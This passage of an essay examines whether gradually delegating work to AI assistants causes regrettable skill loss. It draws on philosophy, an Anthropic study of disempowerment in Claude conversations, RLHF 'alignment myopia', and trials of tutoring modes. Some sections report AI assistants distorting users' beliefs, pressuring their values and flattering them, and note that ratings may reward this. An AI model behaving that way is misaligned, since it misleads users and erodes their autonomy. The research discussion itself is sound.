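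Kahn's argument applies less well to a person's own skills. One traveller could reasonably ignore the effect of their choices on the Ithaca train, because they had almost no influence over it. The newsletter team can't reasonably ignore the effect on its ability to write, which depends almost entirely on its own choices. The team's problem is also easier to solve, because it doesn't need 10,000 other people to agree.

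### Good orders that nobody designed

Plenty of good outcomes are unchosen too. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble on institutions that result from what people do but that nobody planned. Language is a clear example. Nobody designed English, and its speakers never decided to drop most of Old English's word endings, but few want them back.

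Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known economic version of this idea in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without needing to know why. A planner couldn't do as well, because no planner knows what each firm could use instead. Hayek thought people would admire the price system far more if somebody had designed it.

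A follower of Hayek might prefer the newsletter team's drift to a plan. The team knew which afternoons it was wasting, while a five-year AI strategy written in January would have been mostly guesses.

Kahn agreed with much of this. By the late 1970s he was running the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that decided which American airlines could fly where, and he wanted to let the airlines decide for themselves. Kahn (1979), in *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World*, admitted that he couldn't predict what they would do, but he saw no reason to prefer regulators who couldn't predict it either. He also complained that his opponents expected guarantees from anyone proposing a change. Twenty years after Ithaca lost its train, he thought it was too much to ask for a guarantee that no town would lose its service even temporarily.

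Kahn's two positions are compatible, because small decisions produce good outcomes in some conditions and bad ones in others. When tin becomes scarce, everyone who buys it pays more, so their decisions reflect the scarcity. The Ithaca traveller who caught the bus paid nothing extra for making the train's closure more likely. AI users are mostly in the traveller's position. A subscription costs the same whether the subscriber is losing a valuable skill or a useless one, so Hayek's defence of unplanned outcomes is weaker for AI use than for tin.

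People usually examine an option before choosing it, so if nobody chose an outcome, there is one less reason to think it good, but that is no reason to think it bad. In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "drifting" to mean making a life-changing decision through small steps and recognising it only afterwards. People drift into happy marriages and satisfying careers as well as into debt.

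### Three standards of regret

If being unchosen doesn't make an outcome regrettable, something else has to. Three standards seem possible:

- **Foresight:** the person would have refused the end state if someone had shown it to them at the start.
- **Hindsight:** the person rejects the end state afterwards, on reflection.
- **Welfare:** the person is worse off, whatever they think about it.

Imagine that Ruth, one of the newsletter's editors, is proud of her writing in January. Two years later, she can't write a readable page about a boiler without AI. She spends her afternoons visiting tenants and is content.

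This outcome is probably regrettable by the foresight standard, because in January Ruth would have been appalled to learn that she would lose the ability to write. But the standard is too broad, since many 20-year-olds would recoil from the life they will enjoy at 50. The answer also depends on what Ruth sees. She would refuse if she saw only the unreadable page, but she might accept if she also saw the lonely widower who looks forward to her visit every Thursday. Some bad outcomes could also pass the standard, since an exhausted person may be delighted to hear that they will never have to write again.

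By the hindsight standard, Ruth has nothing to regret. This respects her opinion, but her opinion is worth less if she doesn't know what has happened. The newsletter may have been telling tenants for a year that they can't claim compensation when they can. If so, she is content only because she doesn't know about the error. The standard works only if she learns the facts before she judges the outcome.

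Even a well-informed person can be glad about a bad decision. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. She will probably love the child and be unable to wish it had never existed, but she still had good reason to wait. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), Elizabeth Harman uses such cases to argue that expecting to be glad about a choice is often a poor reason to make it. Ruth wouldn't give up her friendship with the widower, but perhaps she could have visited him and kept writing one article a month.

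To apply the welfare standard, we need to know what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, Ruth has gained. If getting what one wants is what matters, the answer depends on whether her old wish to be a writer still counts now that she has dropped it. If skill and achievement are good in themselves, she has lost something, though her friendships may be worth more. Caosun and Aral's result that free choosers avoid the trap relies on a version of the welfare standard. In their basic model, that version counts only output, so it leaves out Ruth's pride in writing well.

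The danger of the welfare standard is that it lets an outsider declare any contented person worse off. This is less of a worry when almost everybody would recognise the harm, as with lower pay, wrong advice, or being unable to work during an outage.

Welfare seems to be what ultimately matters, because foresight and hindsight both give the wrong answer in cases like these. But both are useful evidence about welfare. If Ruth would have refused the end state in January and also rejects it two years later, it has very probably left her worse off. When her earlier and later opinions differ, it matters why she changed her mind.

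### When delegation changes the judge

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it shifts, without the person intending or noticing it, to fit what they can get. He distinguishes this from deliberately training yourself to want less, and from learning what you like by trying it. Ruth now says she never much enjoyed writing. She may have discovered that she prefers dealing with people, or she may have stopped wanting to write because it had become hard.

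Elster thought one could sometimes tell these apart by bringing the old option back. If someone lent the fox a ladder, he would still leave the grapes alone if he had tasted them and found them sour, but he would eat them if he had only been consoling himself. If Ruth recovered her skill and still preferred visiting tenants, her contentment would look much more like learning.

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill similarly wrote that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. Ruth qualifies, since she has lived both ways. But Mill also thought that people easily lose the capacity for higher pleasures if they don't use it, and then choose lower ones because they can no longer enjoy anything else. If that has happened to Ruth, she is no longer a good judge. A trainee who has delegated from the first day isn't one either, having never worked any other way.

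L. A. Paul describes a deeper difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She asks how anyone could rationally decide to become a vampire. Nobody can know in advance what being a vampire is like, and becoming one changes what a person wants. Friends who have already become vampires all recommend it, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires. Paul's realistic example is having a first child, which can change a parent's priorities in ways nobody can fully imagine beforehand.

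A week of delegating to AI would not have shown Ruth how her values would change over two years, although being able to try it and then stop makes it less mysterious than becoming a vampire. The foresight standard uses the values Ruth had when she loved writing to judge whether the change was good, and the hindsight standard uses the values she has now that she no longer cares about it. Paul's argument gives a reason to doubt that either set of values should settle the question.

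Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. That question doesn't much help someone who delegates step by step, because they never face the whole choice. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa reply that people can still learn from how such experiences turned out for others. This is more helpful to the newsletter team, which could visit an association that began delegating two years earlier and look at its newsletters, tenants and staff.

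Regret can mislead as much as contentment. In *Temporal Adjustments in the Evaluation of Events*, Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues (1997) asked students about a three-week bicycle tour of California before, during and after it. The students remembered the tour more fondly than they had rated it at the time. An editor who misses writing every word herself may have forgotten the Sunday nights when she had no idea what to write. Part of what she misses may be her younger colleagues, or being the one everybody asked for help.

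### What people thought of their conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give some evidence about both contentment and regret in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

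Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure him into caring less about nature than he really does. Or he might understand the facts and know what he values, but run short of time and send the council an AI-written comment that doesn't express his view.

A conversation seldom shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On the scale for actions, someone who asks "should I send this now?" but stays in charge would rate as mild. Someone who regularly hands over significant decisions rates as moderate, and someone who hands over many decisions in different parts of life as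 severe.

More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose check because a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except "severe". The approximate frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
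| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe cases are rare, but AI assistants have many users. Sharma and colleagues calculate that on a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, though Anthropic's chart shows closer to 9.5%. In software development, the most common use, the figure was below 1%.

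Sharma and colleagues also found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the whole sample. Typically, someone had sent a message drafted by Claude to a partner, an ex or a relative and wished they hadn't. One common comment was "It wasn't me." Signs that people had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and most of these people expressed no regret. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never go back and tell the AI.

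Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether they concerned beliefs, values or actions. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or taken on value judgements that weren't their own, but it was still above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

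This looks like a small primrose path, with people enjoying the help and regretting it once they have acted on it. But the drop in approval comes partly from how Sharma and colleagues identified these cases. They treated expressions of regret as one sign of a distorted action, and people who express regret tend to give poor ratings, as they acknowledge. The exception for false beliefs has the same problem in reverse, because the signs of a false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes".

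The higher approval before anyone had acted doesn't have this problem, and it matters if companies train AI on such ratings. But it doesn't show that people prefer to be disempowered, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The people with false beliefs still illustrate why the hindsight standard fails when people don't know the facts. They were satisfied because they didn't know they were wrong.

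The study is limited as evidence about step-by-step delegation, mainly because Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations and couldn't follow anyone over months. They suggest that small distortions compound over time, but this is conjecture. Within conversations, people who handed over actions mostly did so at a steady level, coming back for help with one decision after another, though a substantial number handed over more and more. Conversations that distorted beliefs, by contrast, mostly got worse as they went on. The study therefore shows little sign that one handover leads to a bigger one, though a single conversation is a short time in which to look for it.

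The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether people were delegating more, confiding more, or rating different conversations.

The study's definition of disempowerment also deliberately excludes skill loss. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered by this definition, because he can still get where he wants to go. By the same reasoning, Ruth would rate as "none" as long as the newsletter expresses what she means. The study therefore supports the view that someone can lose a skill without losing control, but only because it defines control that way. It can't show whether losing the skill was good for Ruth.

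### How to detect use that people don't want

Economists studying social media have developed two methods for finding out whether people would like to use a product less, without waiting for them to regret using it.

One way to test whether people regret how much they use a product is to offer them a limit on their own use, which someone happy with their use would not need. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some of about 2,000 American smartphone users an app that let them set daily limits on their future screen time. These users had no financial reason to set limits, but over 12 weeks they spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less on social media and similar apps than people without the app.

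Allcott and colleagues also offered some people money to cut down on social media during a later period. These people kept using it less after the payments stopped, so using these apps is partly a habit. Someone who understood this would have started cutting down before the payments began, to make the paid weeks easier. The participants hardly did, which is close to melioration. In the researchers' model, self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, though the estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

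The other method can detect a problem even when everyone has perfect self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would want in return for deactivating their TikTok accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They wanted $59 on average, which by the usual economic measure means TikTok benefits its users a lot. But on average these users would also have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, deactivate. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

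The two answers are consistent, because a student who quits alone misses what everyone else is talking about, and there is much less to miss if they all quit. Kahn wanted to know what people would have paid to keep a train they seldom took. Bursztyn and colleagues found the reverse case, in which people would pay to be rid of an app they used all the time.

Apparently nobody has yet applied either method to AI assistants. *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, 2025) came closest, reporting that American users of generative AI would want $98 on average to give it up for a month. But the same sort of question made TikTok look valuable. A programmer might want $98 because AI makes her work better, or because she would look slow beside colleagues who still had it. Someone who uses AI to translate letters from a hospital benefits whether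 or not other people use it.

Researchers could separate these motives by asking the lawyers in a firm how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month while their colleagues kept using it. They could then ask how much the lawyers would have to be paid, or would themselves pay, for the whole firm to stop. They would also need to ask the clients, who might have to wait longer or pay more. People sometimes want a product to disappear because it competes with them. The airlines that opposed Kahn's reforms might have paid a lot to make their new competitors vanish, and their passengers would have been worse off.

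An employer could test whether staff want limits on their use of AI by letting them block it for tasks they choose. A few people already improvise something like this, such as the cancer specialist who made one plan a week by hand. If many workers blocked AI and kept it blocked, that would be good evidence that they had been delegating more than they wanted to.

Neither method would detect a problem in Ruth's case, because both rely on what people want now, and she wants to continue. But an experimenter could combine them with Elster's idea of bringing the old option back. Some randomly chosen delegators would get a month of paid practice at the work they had handed over, and then everyone would choose their own limits. If those who had practised asked for stricter limits than the others, their earlier contentment was probably adaptation, at least in part. If they happily went back to delegating,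 their contentment was probably real. People often grow fond of whatever they have just worked hard at, so the experimenter should wait a few weeks after the practice before asking them.

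## Would an AI that does what its user wants keep the user out of the trap?

Ruth and her colleagues never told their AI system that they wanted to stay able to write. If they had, a good enough assistant might have kept them out of the trap, because the people it was trying to help were the ones at risk.

### The hopeful argument

An intent-aligned assistant tries to do what its user wants. The newsletter team wants good newsletters both this month and next year, and it doesn't want to print bad advice about damp without noticing. In January, an assistant could warn the team that it will get worse at writing articles if it stops. Later, it could point out that the briefs are getting vaguer, or that the team approved six articles in a row without spotting an error the assistant had planted. It could also explain how damp spreads instead of supplying a finished page, and hand some of the articles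 back to the team.

If this worked, the team would take the internality into account because the assistant had pointed it out. The assistant wouldn't always recommend less delegation. For example, it could suggest handing over all the short notices at once.

Forecasting the loss of skill looks feasible. Huang and Vishnoi model a learner who delegates whenever AI does better, and they explain how to fit the model to a real person's records. Someone records which tasks she delegates, occasionally gives her one to do alone, and scores her work and the AI's. The changes in these scores show how fast she forgets and how fast she shifts towards AI, and so whether she is on course to keep the skill or lose it. Huang and Vishnoi have tried this only on artificial data. An assistant would also need its user to do some work unaided, because the tasks she delegates don't show what she can do alone.

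### Which want counts?

The afternoon before the newsletter goes to print, the team asks the assistant for an article about damp. The team wants the article and, less urgently, to keep its knowledge of the building. The definition of intent alignment doesn't settle whether the assistant should write the article or first ask the team which flats are damp and why.

A request is usually the best guide to what people want, and an assistant that second-guessed it would be a nuisance. But there is a deadline every month, so an assistant that always followed the request would never serve the less urgent want, and would help a meliorating team meliorate more efficiently.

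At work, an assistant may follow the employer's wishes instead of the user's. The hospital administrator in Ehsan and colleagues' study wanted treatment plans done 15% faster, and an assistant that served the hospital could deliver that while the staff's skills declined. Even an assistant that did exactly what each user wanted wouldn't protect anyone else. If it fixes a programmer's bug, she gets what she wants, but the solution won't be on Stack Overflow for others to find.

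Using AI can also change what a user wants. If the assistant follows Ruth's present wishes, it will keep writing for her, but following the wishes she had in January means overruling an adult who is content with how things are.

The assistant may even have helped create the wants it serves. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) studied an AI system that offered help without being asked. Users overwhelmingly preferred this, but their accounts suggested that some had begun to put off judging or acting in the hope that help would come. The paper suggests that well-timed help builds trust, which leads people to rely on the system more. The study was too short to show whether this continues.

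### Does a warning change what people do?

Herrnstein and colleagues tested this in the last of their 1993 experiments by giving 36 people 15 minutes to collect one-cent payments from two dispensers on a screen. The waits worked as in the 1986 game with two keys, so the best plan was to choose the slower dispenser every time.

The researchers divided the people into three groups of 12, which differed only in their instructions. They gave one group no hint. They told another that choosing one dispenser repeatedly might change the speed of both. They told the last group which dispenser would speed up both payments if chosen repeatedly, and which would slow both down.

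| Instructions | Choices of the tempting dispenser in the last third of the session | People close to the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 86% | 0 of 12 |
| Vague hint | 73% | 1 of 12 |
| Explicit hint | 40% | 3 of 12 |

If always taking the quicker payment earned 67% of the maximum, as it did in 1986, people earned roughly 70% without a hint and about 83% with the explicit hint. The explicit hint therefore recovered a little less than half of what people lost without it.

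The vague hint helped less as the session went on. People who received it chose the tempting dispenser 58% of the time in the first two thirds of the session and 73% in the last third. Some told the researchers they had ignored the instructions because they didn't fully believe them, or because their own results had made them doubtful. The tempting dispenser did deliver its reward sooner every time, just as the AI's article about damp is better than the one the team would have written that afternoon. Several others who kept choosing badly could state a sensible rule afterward, so they may have understood it without following it.

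An assistant might instead show people how much they delegate. Herrnstein and colleagues tried something similar in an earlier experiment with 64 people. Half of them saw an arrow that tracked the mix of their recent choices, but nobody told them what it meant. The arrow made no significant difference overall, though it seemed to help a little when payments depended on the last six choices, but not when they depended on the last 20.

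A real assistant could do more than these experimenters did by repeating the warning, basing it on the user's own work, and saying exactly what to do. Its users would also have more at stake than a few dollars. But they would have to believe a forecast about next year while getting good results from AI every day.

### Training on early approval

Companies may also train assistants in ways that make such warnings unlikely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare answers and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this method relies on the assumption that what people like now will be good for them later. They call the neglect of later effects "alignment myopia".

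Suppose the AI could answer the team's request by writing a finished article about damp, or by asking what the tenants have already tried and suggesting an outline. Someone comparing the two answers will probably prefer the article because it saves effort. What the team would have learned from the second answer becomes useful months later, after the rating is done. These ratings measure the direct gain from delegation but not the internality, so training on them can give the internality zero weight even if the team would have given it more.

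*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Liu, Christian and colleagues, also treats deskilling as a mismatch between what companies reward AI for and what users need. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes overreliance, a mistake on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a habit of letting AI replace one's own judgement and learning. A rating of a single answer might catch overreliance, but it can't reveal a habit.

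The evidence on flattery fits this argument. Cheng and colleagues found in a 2026 *Science* paper, cited by Denton and colleagues, that flattering AI made people less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict or to repair the relationship. People tend to enjoy being told they are right, so immediate ratings could reward flattery too. Sharma and colleagues found higher approval for conversations with more potential to disempower the user. In a study by Kewenig and colleagues, office workers wrote better documents with a more demanding interface but rated the AI as less helpful.

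An assistant that argues with people instead of flattering them may not teach them much either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people detected misinformation better with the AI's help but came to depend on it for confirmation. Their own ability to spot fake content got worse, while their ability to recognise real content stayed about the same.

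None of these studies shows that training on ratings causes people to lose skills. Denton and colleagues review other people's research and don't test the link, and they say training is one influence among many. Companies can also train models on written principles, though Denton and colleagues think these methods still mostly judge answers one at a time.

A longer view doesn't help if companies measure the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues give the example of systems that recommend videos and posts. The developers of these systems first aimed for clicks, then realised that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted in the long run, and often switched to measuring whether users came back. But people also come back to things that are bad for them. For example, a newsletter team that can no longer write without AI will renew its subscription every year.

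### Assistants that teach

Some companies already offer assistants that hold back answers. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes two. ChatGPT's Study Mode asks questions and gives hints instead of showing the full answer, and Gemini's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks that the user has understood. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own team admits that students can use the standard version of ChatGPT as an "answer machine".

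OpenAI tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used ordinary online resources without AI. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, though technical problems had reduced some students' study time. OpenAI described the results as early and said it still had to find out whether the gains last.

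Google ran a larger trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes used Guided Learning in some of their lessons for about two months. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classes, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice as much. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. The teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions, so the AI wasn't solely responsible for the result.

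*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit from AI that teachers helped to design.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI and Google were testing their own products, and neither trial compared the learning mode with the ordinary assistant. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British schools, compared chat tutoring with pre-written hints. Bastani and colleagues' school experiment did compare a tutor with an ordinary chatbot, and the tutor had better results.

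But ordinary assistants can teach too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did, mostly standard ChatGPT. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without it right afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

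In their logs, 61% of the AI users worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work for them and 27% did both. Those who had it do the work handed in better essays than students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. The students chose how to use AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this.

So people who want to learn may not need a special mode. But these students had a fixed amount of time, and they knew that they would be tested and that their payment depended on their performance. A newsletter team faces no such test, and if AI saves it 20 minutes, it can spend them visiting a tenant instead of reading about damp.

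### Practice on a schedule

An assistant could also preserve its user's skills by handing back some of the work. *Brainrot* (2026) proposes gentle measures, such as an assistant that suggests stopping when it notices over-reliance or a long session, and strict ones, such as enforced time limits. It says strict measures will probably be necessary to protect people.

The newsletter's assistant might return every third repair article to the team. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a learner who sticks to a fixed share *x* can't slide into full delegation. Her skill settles at

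(1 − *x*) / (1 − *x* + *Δx*)

With the rate of forgetting *Δ* set at 2 and two thirds of the articles delegated, she keeps a skill of 0.2 instead of losing it completely. But if the AI's skill is 0.5, her average squared error is 0.38, compared with 0.25 if the AI wrote everything, because she writes a third of the articles with less skill than the AI. The schedule improves the work only if she writes more than two thirds of the articles herself, or more than eight ninths if the AI's skill is 0.8. A little practice is therefore hard to justify by the quality of the work alone, and a better reason for it is to be able to cope with an outage or recognise a bad article.

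For experts, who relearn quickly, practice may cost less than these numbers suggest.

The assistant could instead limit how quickly people come to rely on it. Huang and Vishnoi prove that slower changes in reliance help people who are less skilled than the AI, because they have more time to improve before they delegate everything. But slower changes harm people who are more skilled, because they take longer to stop using an inferior tool.

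They also consider a lopsided rule, in which people reduce their reliance twice as fast when they outperform the AI. This widens the range of starting points from which people keep their skill. But their equations imply that it helps only people who start out better than the AI, since anyone who starts below that level and is heading for full delegation never outperforms it. In the model, then, increasing reliance slowly and cutting it quickly helps people keep their skill. As AI improves, fewer people will outperform it, so the slow increase will matter more.

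### Paternalism, rivals and limits set in advance

Someone who asks for a translation of a hospital letter needs the translation rather than a language lesson. An assistant that withheld help to protect her skills would be paternalistic and often wrong, because much delegation is beneficial specialization. Denton and colleagues accept that people disagree about what a good life is and don't want companies to impose one idea of it. They want training to balance present and later interests, with openness about whose interests count.

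An assistant that held back would also lose users, because anyone who gets a quiz instead of an article can easily switch to a rival's product. Google notes that voluntary take-up of new educational tools is often only about 5%. A company might therefore offer a learning mode but hesitate to make it the default, although *Introducing study mode* says that OpenAI plans to train this behaviour into its main models.

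The best reply to both objections is to let users set limits in advance. In January the team could tell its assistant to return every third repair article and to refuse any change to that rule until the end of March. Refusing help would then hardly be paternalistic, because the team had asked for it. A rival that ignored such limits would be a worse product for people who wanted them. The limits would also record what the team wanted before its habits changed, and Ruth would be free to change her mind when they expired.

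People have long restrained themselves in similar ways. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that customs such as three meals a day and a nine-to-five working day exist partly because people choose badly when they consider each occasion separately. The smartphone users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment also chose to limit themselves. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, a limit could also spare the junior researcher the effort of resisting AI. If the limit made AI completely unavailable for both the long and the short project, her best choice would be worth as much as it was before AI.

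But a limit set in one assistant doesn't apply in another, and a team in a hurry may switch. People also have to suspect a problem before they ask for a limit, and a loss of skill is easy to miss, unlike an evening lost to scrolling. Even explicit instructions brought only three people in 12 close to the best plan.

Beginners are in the weakest position, because they may not know which skills they will need. In Sierra Leone, teachers decided how their pupils would use AI, and 69% of the pupils completed the 12 hours Google had asked for. A trainee at work would need an employer to decide how they use AI, and the employer may care more about this month's output.
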